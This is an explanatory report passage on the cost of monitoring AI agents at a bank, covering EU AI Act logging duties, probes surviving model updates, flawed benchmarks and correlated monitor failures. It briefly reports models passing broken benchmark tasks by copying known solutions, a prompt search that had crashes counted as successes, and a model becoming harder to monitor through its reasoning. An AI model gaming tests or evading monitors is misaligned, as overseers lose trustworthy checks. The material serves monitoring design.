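The EU AI Act sets the most detailed logging duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. An agent that only opens bank accounts is probably not in this category, but it probably would be if the bank also let it decide who gets an overdraft.

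The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own high-risk agent on another company's model is usually both.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | A recorder built into the system |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Both, for logs they control | Storage and a deletion rule |
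| Monitor the system in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Someone who follows the provider's instructions and reports risks |
| Collect and analyse data on performance after sale (Article 72) | Provider | A plan, and a way to get data from deployers |
| Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days (Article 73) | Mainly the provider | Logs that staff can search quickly |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

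The wording gives providers wide discretion. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields, specify a format or require a hash chain. Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, but doesn't require a provider to have every transcript read. A cautious provider could install everything described so far, while another might comply with a simple event log and a quarterly review.

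The bank's plan to delete text after 90 days would fall short of the six-month minimum if the text counts as part of the logs. Keeping six months of text would take about 440 GB of storage, which is a small expense. Banks also have to include these logs in the records they keep under financial law, and that may well take more work than storing them.

Regulators can ask for access too. The provider of a high-risk system must give authorities the system's automatic logs if they make a reasoned request. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, such as the one the bank rents, through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In principle, an auditor the developer didn't choose could then get the access Casper and colleagues want.

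### What officials expected compliance to cost

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, its impact assessment drew on a study by Renda and colleagues, led by the Brussels research institute CEPS. The study estimated the hours of work each requirement would take and multiplied them by wages. Its example was an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per system |
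|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the system's price for a provider that did none of this work before. The Commission expected most firms to do much of it anyway, and its own estimate was only €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It counted human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user.

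Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. This cost is per firm rather than per AI system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the high figures to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He calculated that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which is about the cost of setting up the most expensive quality management system and running it for a year.

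Researchers from CEPS replied that Mueller had misread their study. The 17% applies only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements, many firms already have a quality management system, and the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. They are right that the 17% should not be treated as an average. But a small firm that is new to regulated work may well meet none of the requirements, and an average would not help it plan for its own costs.

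The disagreement over cost is mostly about what firms would do without the law. A provider that already has good habits and procedures might pay €6,500 for its first system. One that starts from nothing would pay at least €222,000 in the first year, which is more than the system itself cost. If it then builds nine more systems, the set-up cost falls to about €19,000 to €33,000 per system, so small providers pay the most per system sold.

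A small deployer that buys a finished system has much lower costs, because the provider is responsible for the quality management system. The deployer's main expense in the Commission's figures is human oversight, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each high-risk agent. The firm with fifty small agents would still pay €250,000 to €400,000 a year if all of them were high-risk. The provider will presumably also pass on some of its own costs in the price.

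Nobody has yet tested these estimates against what firms spend to comply, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. The estimates also predate agents that run 10,000 times a day. They cover mainly staff time for each system or firm, and leave out the cost of having a second model read what the first one did. This costs the bank $1.1 million a year if the second model reads everything. The Act does not require this much reading, so a bank could meet its logging duties for a few thousand euros a year without anyone checking whether the agent searched for the right name.

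## What does it cost to keep the tools working as models change?

A bank that checks whether its agent searched for the right name has to keep that check working when the developer replaces the model. In March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor ran on GPT-5.4. By September the company had reached GPT-6 Astra, after GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A customer can skip some versions, but only while the developer still offers the one the customer already uses.

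Programmers use the term technical debt for the later work that a quick solution creates. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning creates more of it than ordinary software. A programmer can change one part of a well-built ordinary program and leave the rest alone, but changing one input to a machine learning system can alter how much weight every other input should get. The researchers call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

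Even an improvement can do damage. If one program's output was always slightly too high, a model trained on that output has learned to allow for the error, and correcting it makes the model wrong. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and give no measurements, but their examples fit AI monitors well:

| What the monitor relies on | What a new model can change | What the bank would notice |
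|---|---|---|
| A probe's weights | The pattern of internal values that indicates harm | Nothing, until someone tests the probe |
| A threshold | How high ordinary runs score | More alarms, or fewer |
| Instructions to a monitoring model | How that model interprets them | Missed faults, if anyone looks for them |
| Log fields | Their names and structure | Zeros and empty columns |

After a model change, the same threshold can flag too many runs or too few. Suppose the monitor's scores for harmless runs follow a bell curve, and the bank flags the top 0.1%, or ten runs a day. If the new model's harmless runs score half a standard deviation higher, the threshold flags about 48 a day. If they score half a standard deviation lower, it flags about two. If bad runs had averaged four standard deviations above harmless ones and their scores fall by the same amount, the monitor catches 66% of them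 instead of 82%. The drop is more dangerous than the rise because the bank could mistake fewer alarms for better behavior by the model.

### Does an old probe work on a new model?

The cost of keeping a probe working depends on how the developer changed the model and what the probe looks for. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, changed the models in 12 ways and tested the same probes again, in 2,520 comparisons. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

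Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm to the probes. Their AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did much more harm, even when it trained only a small add-on to the model. Depending on the method, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes that detect personal data had a large drop in 57% of all comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones with similar wording.

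*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the original type of test, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on requests from other sources.

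The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and unsafe examples share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person. Duan's most stable probes used the same set. The bank can't tell from either result whether a probe for skipped sanctions checks would keep working after a model change.

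A threshold can also stop working while AUC stays stable, because AUC measures only the order of the scores. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the successors trained on reasoning text. Changing the data had an even larger effect. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another collection.

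Tsatsos also looked for a way to avoid retesting. In the successor models, the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the turn did not predict how well the probe worked. An operator therefore still has to retest the probe.

### Repairing a probe, or moving it to another developer's model

Fine-tuning usually moves the signal without destroying it. When Duan retrained a sample of the damaged probes on the updated models, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. A cheaper repair needs no labelled examples. The operator runs the same texts through the old and new models, calculates a formula that converts the new internal values into the old ones, and applies it before running the old probe.

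This repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost accuracy or reached an AUC of 0.70. But average recovery was nearly complete for the two types of probe that had lost the most accuracy. The repair requires the old model's internal values, so the operator should save them before deleting the model.

Switching to another developer's model is harder. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same dimensions. The probes failed because the same internal values mean different things in the two models.

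Bakker and Louizos, at Qualcomm, get around this by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts. Their safety probes use 600. For each new text, the program calculates the angle between the model's internal values for that text and those for each reference text, and the probe takes the 600 angles as input. To move the probe to a new model, the operator runs the reference texts through that model once, without labelling anything.

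| Model being monitored | AUC, BeaverTails | AUC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model the probe was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model from the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

BeaverTails and Toxic-chat are public collections of prompts. The last three models came from outside the group used to develop the method, and their BeaverTails figures are uncertain because they produced few unsafe replies. In a separate test, a transferred probe was used to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem. It scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the information was present in the model but the transferred probe failed to detect it. An operator can therefore use a transferred probe on a new model's first day, but still needs labelled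 examples to find out whether it works.

When the monitor is a language model, the bank replaces its instructions rather than its weights. The effort this takes seems to vary. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model classifiers and saw no significant improvement, which suggests that exact wording matters little when the model judges a single request. But OpenAI's monitor for whole runs depended partly on instructions tuned for one model.

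### Test suites go wrong too

After replacing a model, the bank reruns its tests, which helps only if the tests are right. Until February 2026, OpenAI tracked its models with SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the set was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. These 138 made up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all the problems have flawed tests, but the audit can't show how common such flaws are in the rest.

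OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

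*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's two estimates partly because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were too weak to catch incomplete solutions. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's estimates fall to about 23% and 25%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of the tasks were broken, at most 72.6% were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests could explain this, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

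The number of errors found in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, depended heavily on the method of checking. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, first had mathematicians recheck a random sample, and they found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share at 42% after human review. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

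The bank's 200 invented applicants are simpler test cases than research mathematics problems, so fewer should have wrong expected answers at the start. But some answers will become wrong as the bank's rules change. If the bank starts to accept a new kind of identity card, a test that expects the agent to reject it will mark correct behaviour as wrong. With ten such cases, a perfect agent scores 95%, and someone may change its correct behaviour to raise the score.

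### A year of upkeep at the bank

Suppose the bank changes the agent's model four times a year, the monitor's model twice a year, and the agent's instructions or tools once a month. All the hours in this calendar are assumptions. The model charges use the earlier prices of $1.04 for a test run with monitoring and $0.30 to read a stored transcript.

| Event | Times a year | Work each time | Hours a year | Model charges a year |
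|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | 4 | Run 200 applicants five times each, read 60 transcripts, reset the threshold, check the log fields (16 hours) | 64 | $4,160 |
| New model for the monitor | 2 | Score 1,000 stored transcripts, adjust the instructions, reset the threshold (12 hours) | 24 | $600 |
| New instructions or tools | 12 | Run 200 applicants five times each, check the rules affected (4 hours) | 48 | $12,480 |
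| New log format | 2 | Repair the adapters, check each field (8 hours) | 16 | Almost none |
| Review of the test set | 1 | Screen all cases with a model, check the doubtful ones, rewrite 40 (40 hours) | 40 | $120 |
| Planted test cases | 365 | Have the monitor read 20 faulty transcripts | 8, for false alarms | $2,190 |
| Total | | | 200 | $19,550 |

At $100 an hour, the labour costs $20,000, so upkeep comes to about $40,000 a year. The first installation might take 300 hours: 80 for two log adapters, 100 for the test cases, 80 for the dummy database, imitation tools and scorer, and 40 for the monitor's rules and first threshold. At the same rate, that would cost $30,000, which is less than one year of upkeep.

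The bank can easily afford this, since it already spends $1.1 million a year to have the monitor read transcripts. It could also save almost $10,000 by running each applicant once instead of five times after a change in instructions. A fault that affects 1% of runs, regardless of the applicant, would still have an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs.

The firm with fifty small agents can't follow the same schedule, which would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six people. Its assumed budget of $5,000 per agent covers 50 hours of work on each, with nothing left for model charges, so it needs tests and scripts that many agents can share.

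### When the model stops writing down its reasoning

Some model changes remove information that a monitoring tool needs, even though the tool itself still works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The bank could fix a renamed log field in an afternoon, but it couldn't build an adapter to recover reasoning that the model didn't write.

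Suppose a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning catches 80% of bad runs, and another that reads only its tool calls catches 60%. If the runs one misses are unrelated to the runs the other misses, together they catch 92%. If a new model's reasoning is less revealing and the first monitor's rate drops to 40%, the pair still catches 76%. A bank that had installed only the first monitor would now catch half as many bad runs as before. In practice the pair would do somewhat worse than these figures, because both monitors tend to miss the hard cases, and two monitors also raise more false alarms than one.

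If the bank has a single monitor that reads the whole transcript, it may not know which part the monitor relies on. The bank can find out by having the monitor score 200 faulty transcripts twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, for at most $120. If the monitor catches far fewer of the faulty transcripts without the reasoning, the bank should improve its checks on tool calls before the next model arrives.

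### What makes upkeep cheaper

Planted test cases can reveal a failing monitor within days. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of faulty transcripts, and an alarm goes off if it catches 14 or fewer of the 20 planted each day. A healthy monitor would set off about four false alarms a year. If the catch rate fell to 70%, the alarm would have a 58% chance of going off on the first day and a 93% chance of going off within three days.

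The bank has to draw the 20 cases at random from a larger collection, because a monitor given the same transcripts every day will mostly give the same answers. It also needs new cases after each change of model. Transcripts from the old agent only test whether the monitor still detects that agent's mistakes, and the new agent may write and act differently. The bank can make new cases by instructing the new model to skip the sanctions search in a test environment. The case for planted tests is based on calculations like this one, not on a measured saving.

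Sculley and colleagues also recommend watching the monitor's output. If it usually flags 0.1% of runs, and reviewers expect about that rate, a sudden rise or fall is worth investigating. This check costs almost nothing, but a monitor that flagged runs at random could pass it.

They also recommend versioned copies, which means keeping an old input unchanged until someone has tested its replacement. The bank could keep its agent on the old model and the old log format for a week while it tests the new ones. But two versions then need maintenance, even with a shared interface that limits the edits, and the older one gradually goes out of date.

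Scripts remove much of the repeated work. A script that ran the tests, reset the thresholds and compared the log fields might save the bank 88 of its 200 hours. If it took 40 hours to write, it would save that much time in less than six months. Kramár and colleagues already use a program to set thresholds. It tries each possible threshold on a separate set of examples and picks the one with the lowest weighted error.

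Retraining a probe by script is also cheap once the examples have labels. Running 1,000 texts of 2,000 tokens each through a new model would cost about $10 at $5 per million tokens. The labels stay valid if the texts are users' requests, but if they are an agent's own runs, the operator needs some new runs from the new model.

An operator with many probes can also decide which to test first. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, from information available beforehand. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, its ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the damaged ones than simpler methods did. The program learned from only two models and offered little gain on a model it hadn't seen, so it can set the order of the tests but not replace them.

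Automated search can improve the probe's design. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and reduced the error from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53%. The researchers' own best designs did about as well, so the benefit of the search was that it saved design work.

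The search also needed a lot of preparation. Part of the early progress was luck, because a probe's error varies with the random numbers used to start its training. In a related search for prompts that would get past the defences, AlphaEvolve found prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the crashes as successes. Someone has to find and close such loopholes before trusting the result. A bank that needs only one probe would probably spend more on the search than it saved. A developer can spread the cost over many probes and doesn't need to repeat the search for every model, since a good design may need only new weights.

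## Which lessons from factories carry over to software, and which fail?

A developer that uses one good probe design for many models follows an old factory rule, which is to pay for the design once and use it as often as possible. Other lessons from manufacturing can also apply to monitoring tools, but some factory methods rely on facts about physical goods, such as wear and the cost of each copy, that don't hold for software.

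### Removing parts before automating their assembly

In the 1980s, Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, engineers at the University of Rhode Island, promoted a method called design for assembly. Its main step is to get rid of parts. For each part, the designer asks three questions:

- Does it move relative to the parts already in place when the product is in use?
- Does it have to be of a different material, for a fundamental reason?
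- Does it have to be separate so that someone can fit or remove other parts?

If all three answers are no, the designer should try to merge the part with another or do without it.

In *Design for Assembly* (1987), Boothroyd works through a small device made of a spindle, three pieces of stainless steel sheet, and 20 screws, nuts and washers. The spindle has to turn, so it stays separate. The three steel pieces don't move relative to each other and can be made of the same material, so they become a single base. If the spindle snaps into the base, the device needs no fasteners and goes from 24 parts to two.

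An efficiency index measures how far a design is from this minimum. Engineering ToolBox's *DFA* gives the formula:

efficiency = minimum number of parts × ideal time per part ÷ estimated assembly time

The usual ideal time is 3 seconds. Boothroyd puts the original device's assembly cost at 98 cents, which equals about 117 seconds of work at the labour rate implied by another example in the paper. The efficiency is therefore 2 × 3 ÷ 117, or 5%. The redesign cuts the assembly cost by 92%, which reduces the work to about 9 seconds and raises the efficiency to 64%.

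The redesign cuts the total cost from $2.22 to about $1.00. This saves more than the original assembly cost because the redesign also reduces the cost of fasteners and of making the parts. The other example is a cylinder base, where assembly is only $2.98 of the $128.33 total. Replacing the bolted pieces with one casting cuts the total to $51.87.

Boothroyd also compared redesign with automation. Machines could have cut the cost of assembling the original device by 86%. After the redesign, they would save only about 4 cents per device, because little assembly remains. The firm with fifty small agents has the same choice. It can write a script that adds a recorder to all fifty, or pick a framework that records by default.

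The index is less exact than it looks. When Summers and Mocko (2012) had engineering students use the method on a clicker pen, the students' estimates of the assembly time ranged from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds. The highest estimate would give the pen about half the efficiency that the lowest would, so the three questions are probably more useful than the index.

A similar calculation shows how much of the bank's installation work a standard could remove. Of the 300 hours assumed for the first installation, 80 go into log adapters, which a shared format could make unnecessary. The other 220 go into test cases, imitation tools and rules that depend on how the bank opens accounts. The installation is already 73% efficient by this measure, and even perfect standard connections would save only 27% of the hours.

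Boothroyd warns that changing a product already in production just to cut assembly costs would almost certainly not pay, because the factory would need new tooling. This seems too strong given his own figures. Saving 90 cents on assembly for each of 200,000 devices a year comes to $180,000 a year, while the original tooling cost $30,000. Software has no tooling, but late changes still cost money because someone has to test, approve and release them for every agent already in use. It is therefore cheaper to add audit hooks before the firm has fifty agents.

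### Interchangeable parts and the learning curve

Before factories had interchangeable parts, a gunsmith filed each piece of a gun to fit its neighbours, and had to file replacements too. Gauges and agreed tolerances let factories make parts that fitted any gun without filing. Interfaces do the same job for software, as in the modular design that Parnas recommended. But monitors that fit the same interface can still score runs on different scales, and their scores then need converting, much as gun parts once needed filing.

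In *The Role of Product Architecture in the Manufacturing Firm*, Ulrich (1995) distinguishes modular products, where each part does one job and designers can change one part without changing the others, from integral ones, where parts share jobs. Integral products are harder to change but can be lighter, smaller or faster. Boothroyd's merged base is more integral than the three pieces it replaces, because changing one corner now requires new tooling for the whole base.

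A separate language model that reads transcripts is a modular monitor, and the bank can replace it without changing its agent. A probe is closer to an integral design, because it shares the model's computation and may have to change when the model does. Boothroyd's advice to merge therefore suits the laboratory with a billion requests a year, because running costs dominate its bill. Ulrich's case for separation suits the firm with fifty small agents, which pays mostly for installation and upkeep.

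Factories also get cheaper with practice. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, Wright (1936) reported that the average labour per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Suppose the firm's installations followed the same curve and the first cost $10,000. The average would be $8,000 after two, $6,400 after four, and after fifty:

$10,000 × 50^(log₂ 0.8) = $10,000 × 50^(−0.322) ≈ $2,840

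All fifty would cost about $142,000 instead of $500,000. If each doubling saved only 10%, they would cost about $276,000.

The calculation assumes that the fifty installations are alike. Where they are, a programmer can write a script after the first few, and the cost of the scripted work drops almost to zero at once. The cost of deciding what counts as a mistake for each agent falls much more slowly, and a new version of the framework makes some of the experience gained from earlier installations useless.

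### A diagnostic port in every car

Cars are a good example of a physical audit hook. A US rule of February 1993 required makers of cars and light trucks to install on-board diagnostics. The second generation, OBD-II, has been compulsory since the 1996 model year. A computer in the car checks the parts that control emissions, turns on a warning light when one fails and stores a fault code. A mechanic or inspector plugs a scanner into a standard socket and reads the code.

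This made a different kind of inspection possible. States used to test cars by measuring tailpipe emissions. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, required states with inspection programmes to check the car's computer as well, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Amendments to Vehicle Inspection Maintenance Program Requirements Incorporating the Onboard Diagnostic Check* (2001). In a later notice, the EPA reports that most of the 33 state and local areas with emission tests had started using the port.

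Inspectors couldn't rely on onboard diagnostics for cars from 1995 and earlier, which weren't required to have the system, so the EPA expected tailpipe testing to remain necessary "for some time to come". An operator who adds audit hooks only to new agents will likewise need another way to inspect the old ones until they are retired.

For heavy trucks, which had to comply later, the EPA projected extra hardware costs of about $60 per diesel engine and $70 per gasoline engine, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Onboard diagnostics for emission control systems*. Work Truck reports that the engine makers' association expected to pay more. The EPA's estimate leaves out the engineering work, which the agency let manufacturers spread over several years. From 2010 to 2012, each manufacturer had to certify only one family of engines, and from 2013 all of them, according to Automotive Fleet. Diesel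 engines for vehicles under 14,000 pounds needed no extra hardware, because they had complied with similar rules since 2004.

The truck rule also requires manufacturers to give repair shops the information they need to use the system, according to an EPA fact sheet. Without that information, only the manufacturer's own mechanics might be able to use the port. The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the standard port, so an auditor may need a different adapter for each provider.

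A diagnostic port can also lack useful data. EPA's *Vehicle Emissions On-Board Diagnostics (OBD)* links to a list of vehicles that show up as "Not Ready" at inspection, meaning they haven't completed all their self-checks. An inspector who looked only for fault codes would pass such a car. AI audit hooks need a similar signal, because an empty list of alerts can mean either that the agent behaved well or that the monitor never ran.

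Checks are harder to standardize for AI agents than for cars. Emission controls do much the same job in every car, so regulators could decide once what the car's computer should check. A standard port on a bank's AI agent could show that the agent ran a sanctions search, but not whether it searched for the right name, unless someone had written that check for the bank.

### When copying costs nothing

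A car factory pays for steel and labour every time it makes a car. Reeves (1992) points out in *What Is Software Design?* that software has almost no such cost. In his view, the equivalent of the factory is the compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a program that runs, usually within minutes. He sees programmers as designers and counts testing and debugging as part of design, which is extremely expensive.

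Selling more copies of a monitoring tool spreads its design cost over more users but doesn't make each copy cheaper to produce. A tool that costs $2 million to build costs $2 million per user with one user, $2,000 with a thousand and $2 with a million. But however many other banks use the tool, the bank still pays $0.64 per run to have a model read the transcript and people review the false alarms. Factory methods for cutting unit costs apply better to this reading and reviewing than to the software.

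Reeves concludes that the software industry is unlikely to solve its problems by imitating hardware makers. His claim that design is expensive needs some revision, because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). They have done less to reduce the cost of checking whether the program is correct. OpenAI, for example, still needed researchers and engineers to judge hundreds of test tasks that its automated filter had flagged.

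Reducing the number of parts also works differently in software. Boothroyd could see that a snap fit replaced four screws, but the connections between parts of a program can be invisible. Reeves describes a project where one module had to call another at a particular moment, but the designers had hidden the place where the call belonged. His team found this too late to change the design and added workarounds until every new fix was likely to break an older one. The programmers had to offer unpaid overtime before their managers agreed to a redesign.

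The bank takes a similar risk by having its ten agents share one trace adapter. If a mistake in the adapter drops the sanctions search from every trace, all ten agents lose that check at once. Ten separate adapters would be more work but probably wouldn't all have the same mistake.

### Why sampling copies finds nothing new

A factory that makes bolts can test a sample from each batch. If 2% of the bolts have cracks, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one cracked bolt. This works because cracks come from variation in the metal or the machines, so they affect only some bolts.

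Identical copies of a program contain identical faults. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, testing 100 copies with that input reveals no more than testing one. The bank's agent can give different outputs for the same input, so repeating a test on it does provide information, but every run could use the same copy. To find a fault in the design, testers have to vary the inputs.

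Showing that a program is reliable takes a lot of testing when failures must be very rare. Suppose a program is allowed one failure per billion hours. At that rate, one computer would have to run it for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed, and a thousand computers would need 114 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that statistical testing can't establish such reliability.

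Hardware engineers can also install spares. If three pumps fail independently, each on one day in 1,000, all three fail on the same day once in a billion days. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the success of spares in hardware suggested trying them in software. Identical copies of a program would fail together, so the idea was to have different people each write a version and let the versions vote. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

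### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the program.

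Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. For each case, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight did. By Shape of Code's calculation, independent failures would have produced about 127 shared failures, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

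Some pairs failed together remarkably often. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Version 20 failed 936 times in a million, so chance would predict:

323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3 joint failures

Anyone who had used version 20 to check version 8 would have had a backup that was wrong every time it was needed.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. The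 most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

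### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed in the million further cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

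Using different programming languages didn't remove the problem. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure when at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

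Voting corrected the unusual mistakes but not the common one, so the averages make its benefit look more general than it was. One very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting removes most of its effect. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, just below the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on largely the same inputs.

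The bank should expect something similar if it adds a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous runs. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if the second monitor misses half of the runs that the first misses, 5% would get past both. Doubling the bank's spending from $3,000 to $6,000 a day would then halve its misses rather than cut them tenfold.

A monitor that reads different evidence, as Anthropic's probe does, is a better choice for a second monitor than one from a different maker that reads the same transcript. A check on network connections could catch the copied passport scans even if the agent's account got past every text monitor. No two monitors are guaranteed to fail independently, so the bank should measure how often its monitors miss the same planted cases before relying on both.

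### The CrowdStrike outage

Many organisations protect their computers with the same monitoring tool, so they share its faults. The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitor called Falcon that watches for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, where it can observe almost everything a machine does.

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a small file with new patterns for Falcon to look for. Computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) notes that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but that many of them ran critical services.

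CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the fault to a mismatch between the definition of one type of pattern, which had 21 fields, and the monitor's code, which supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier file accepted any value in the last field, so the monitor never read it. Then one of the new patterns required a particular value there. The monitor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and because it ran in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

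CrowdStrike had a program that checked each file before release. But the program and the file were both based on the same wrong assumption, that the monitor would receive 21 values, so the program approved the file. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also shared errors.

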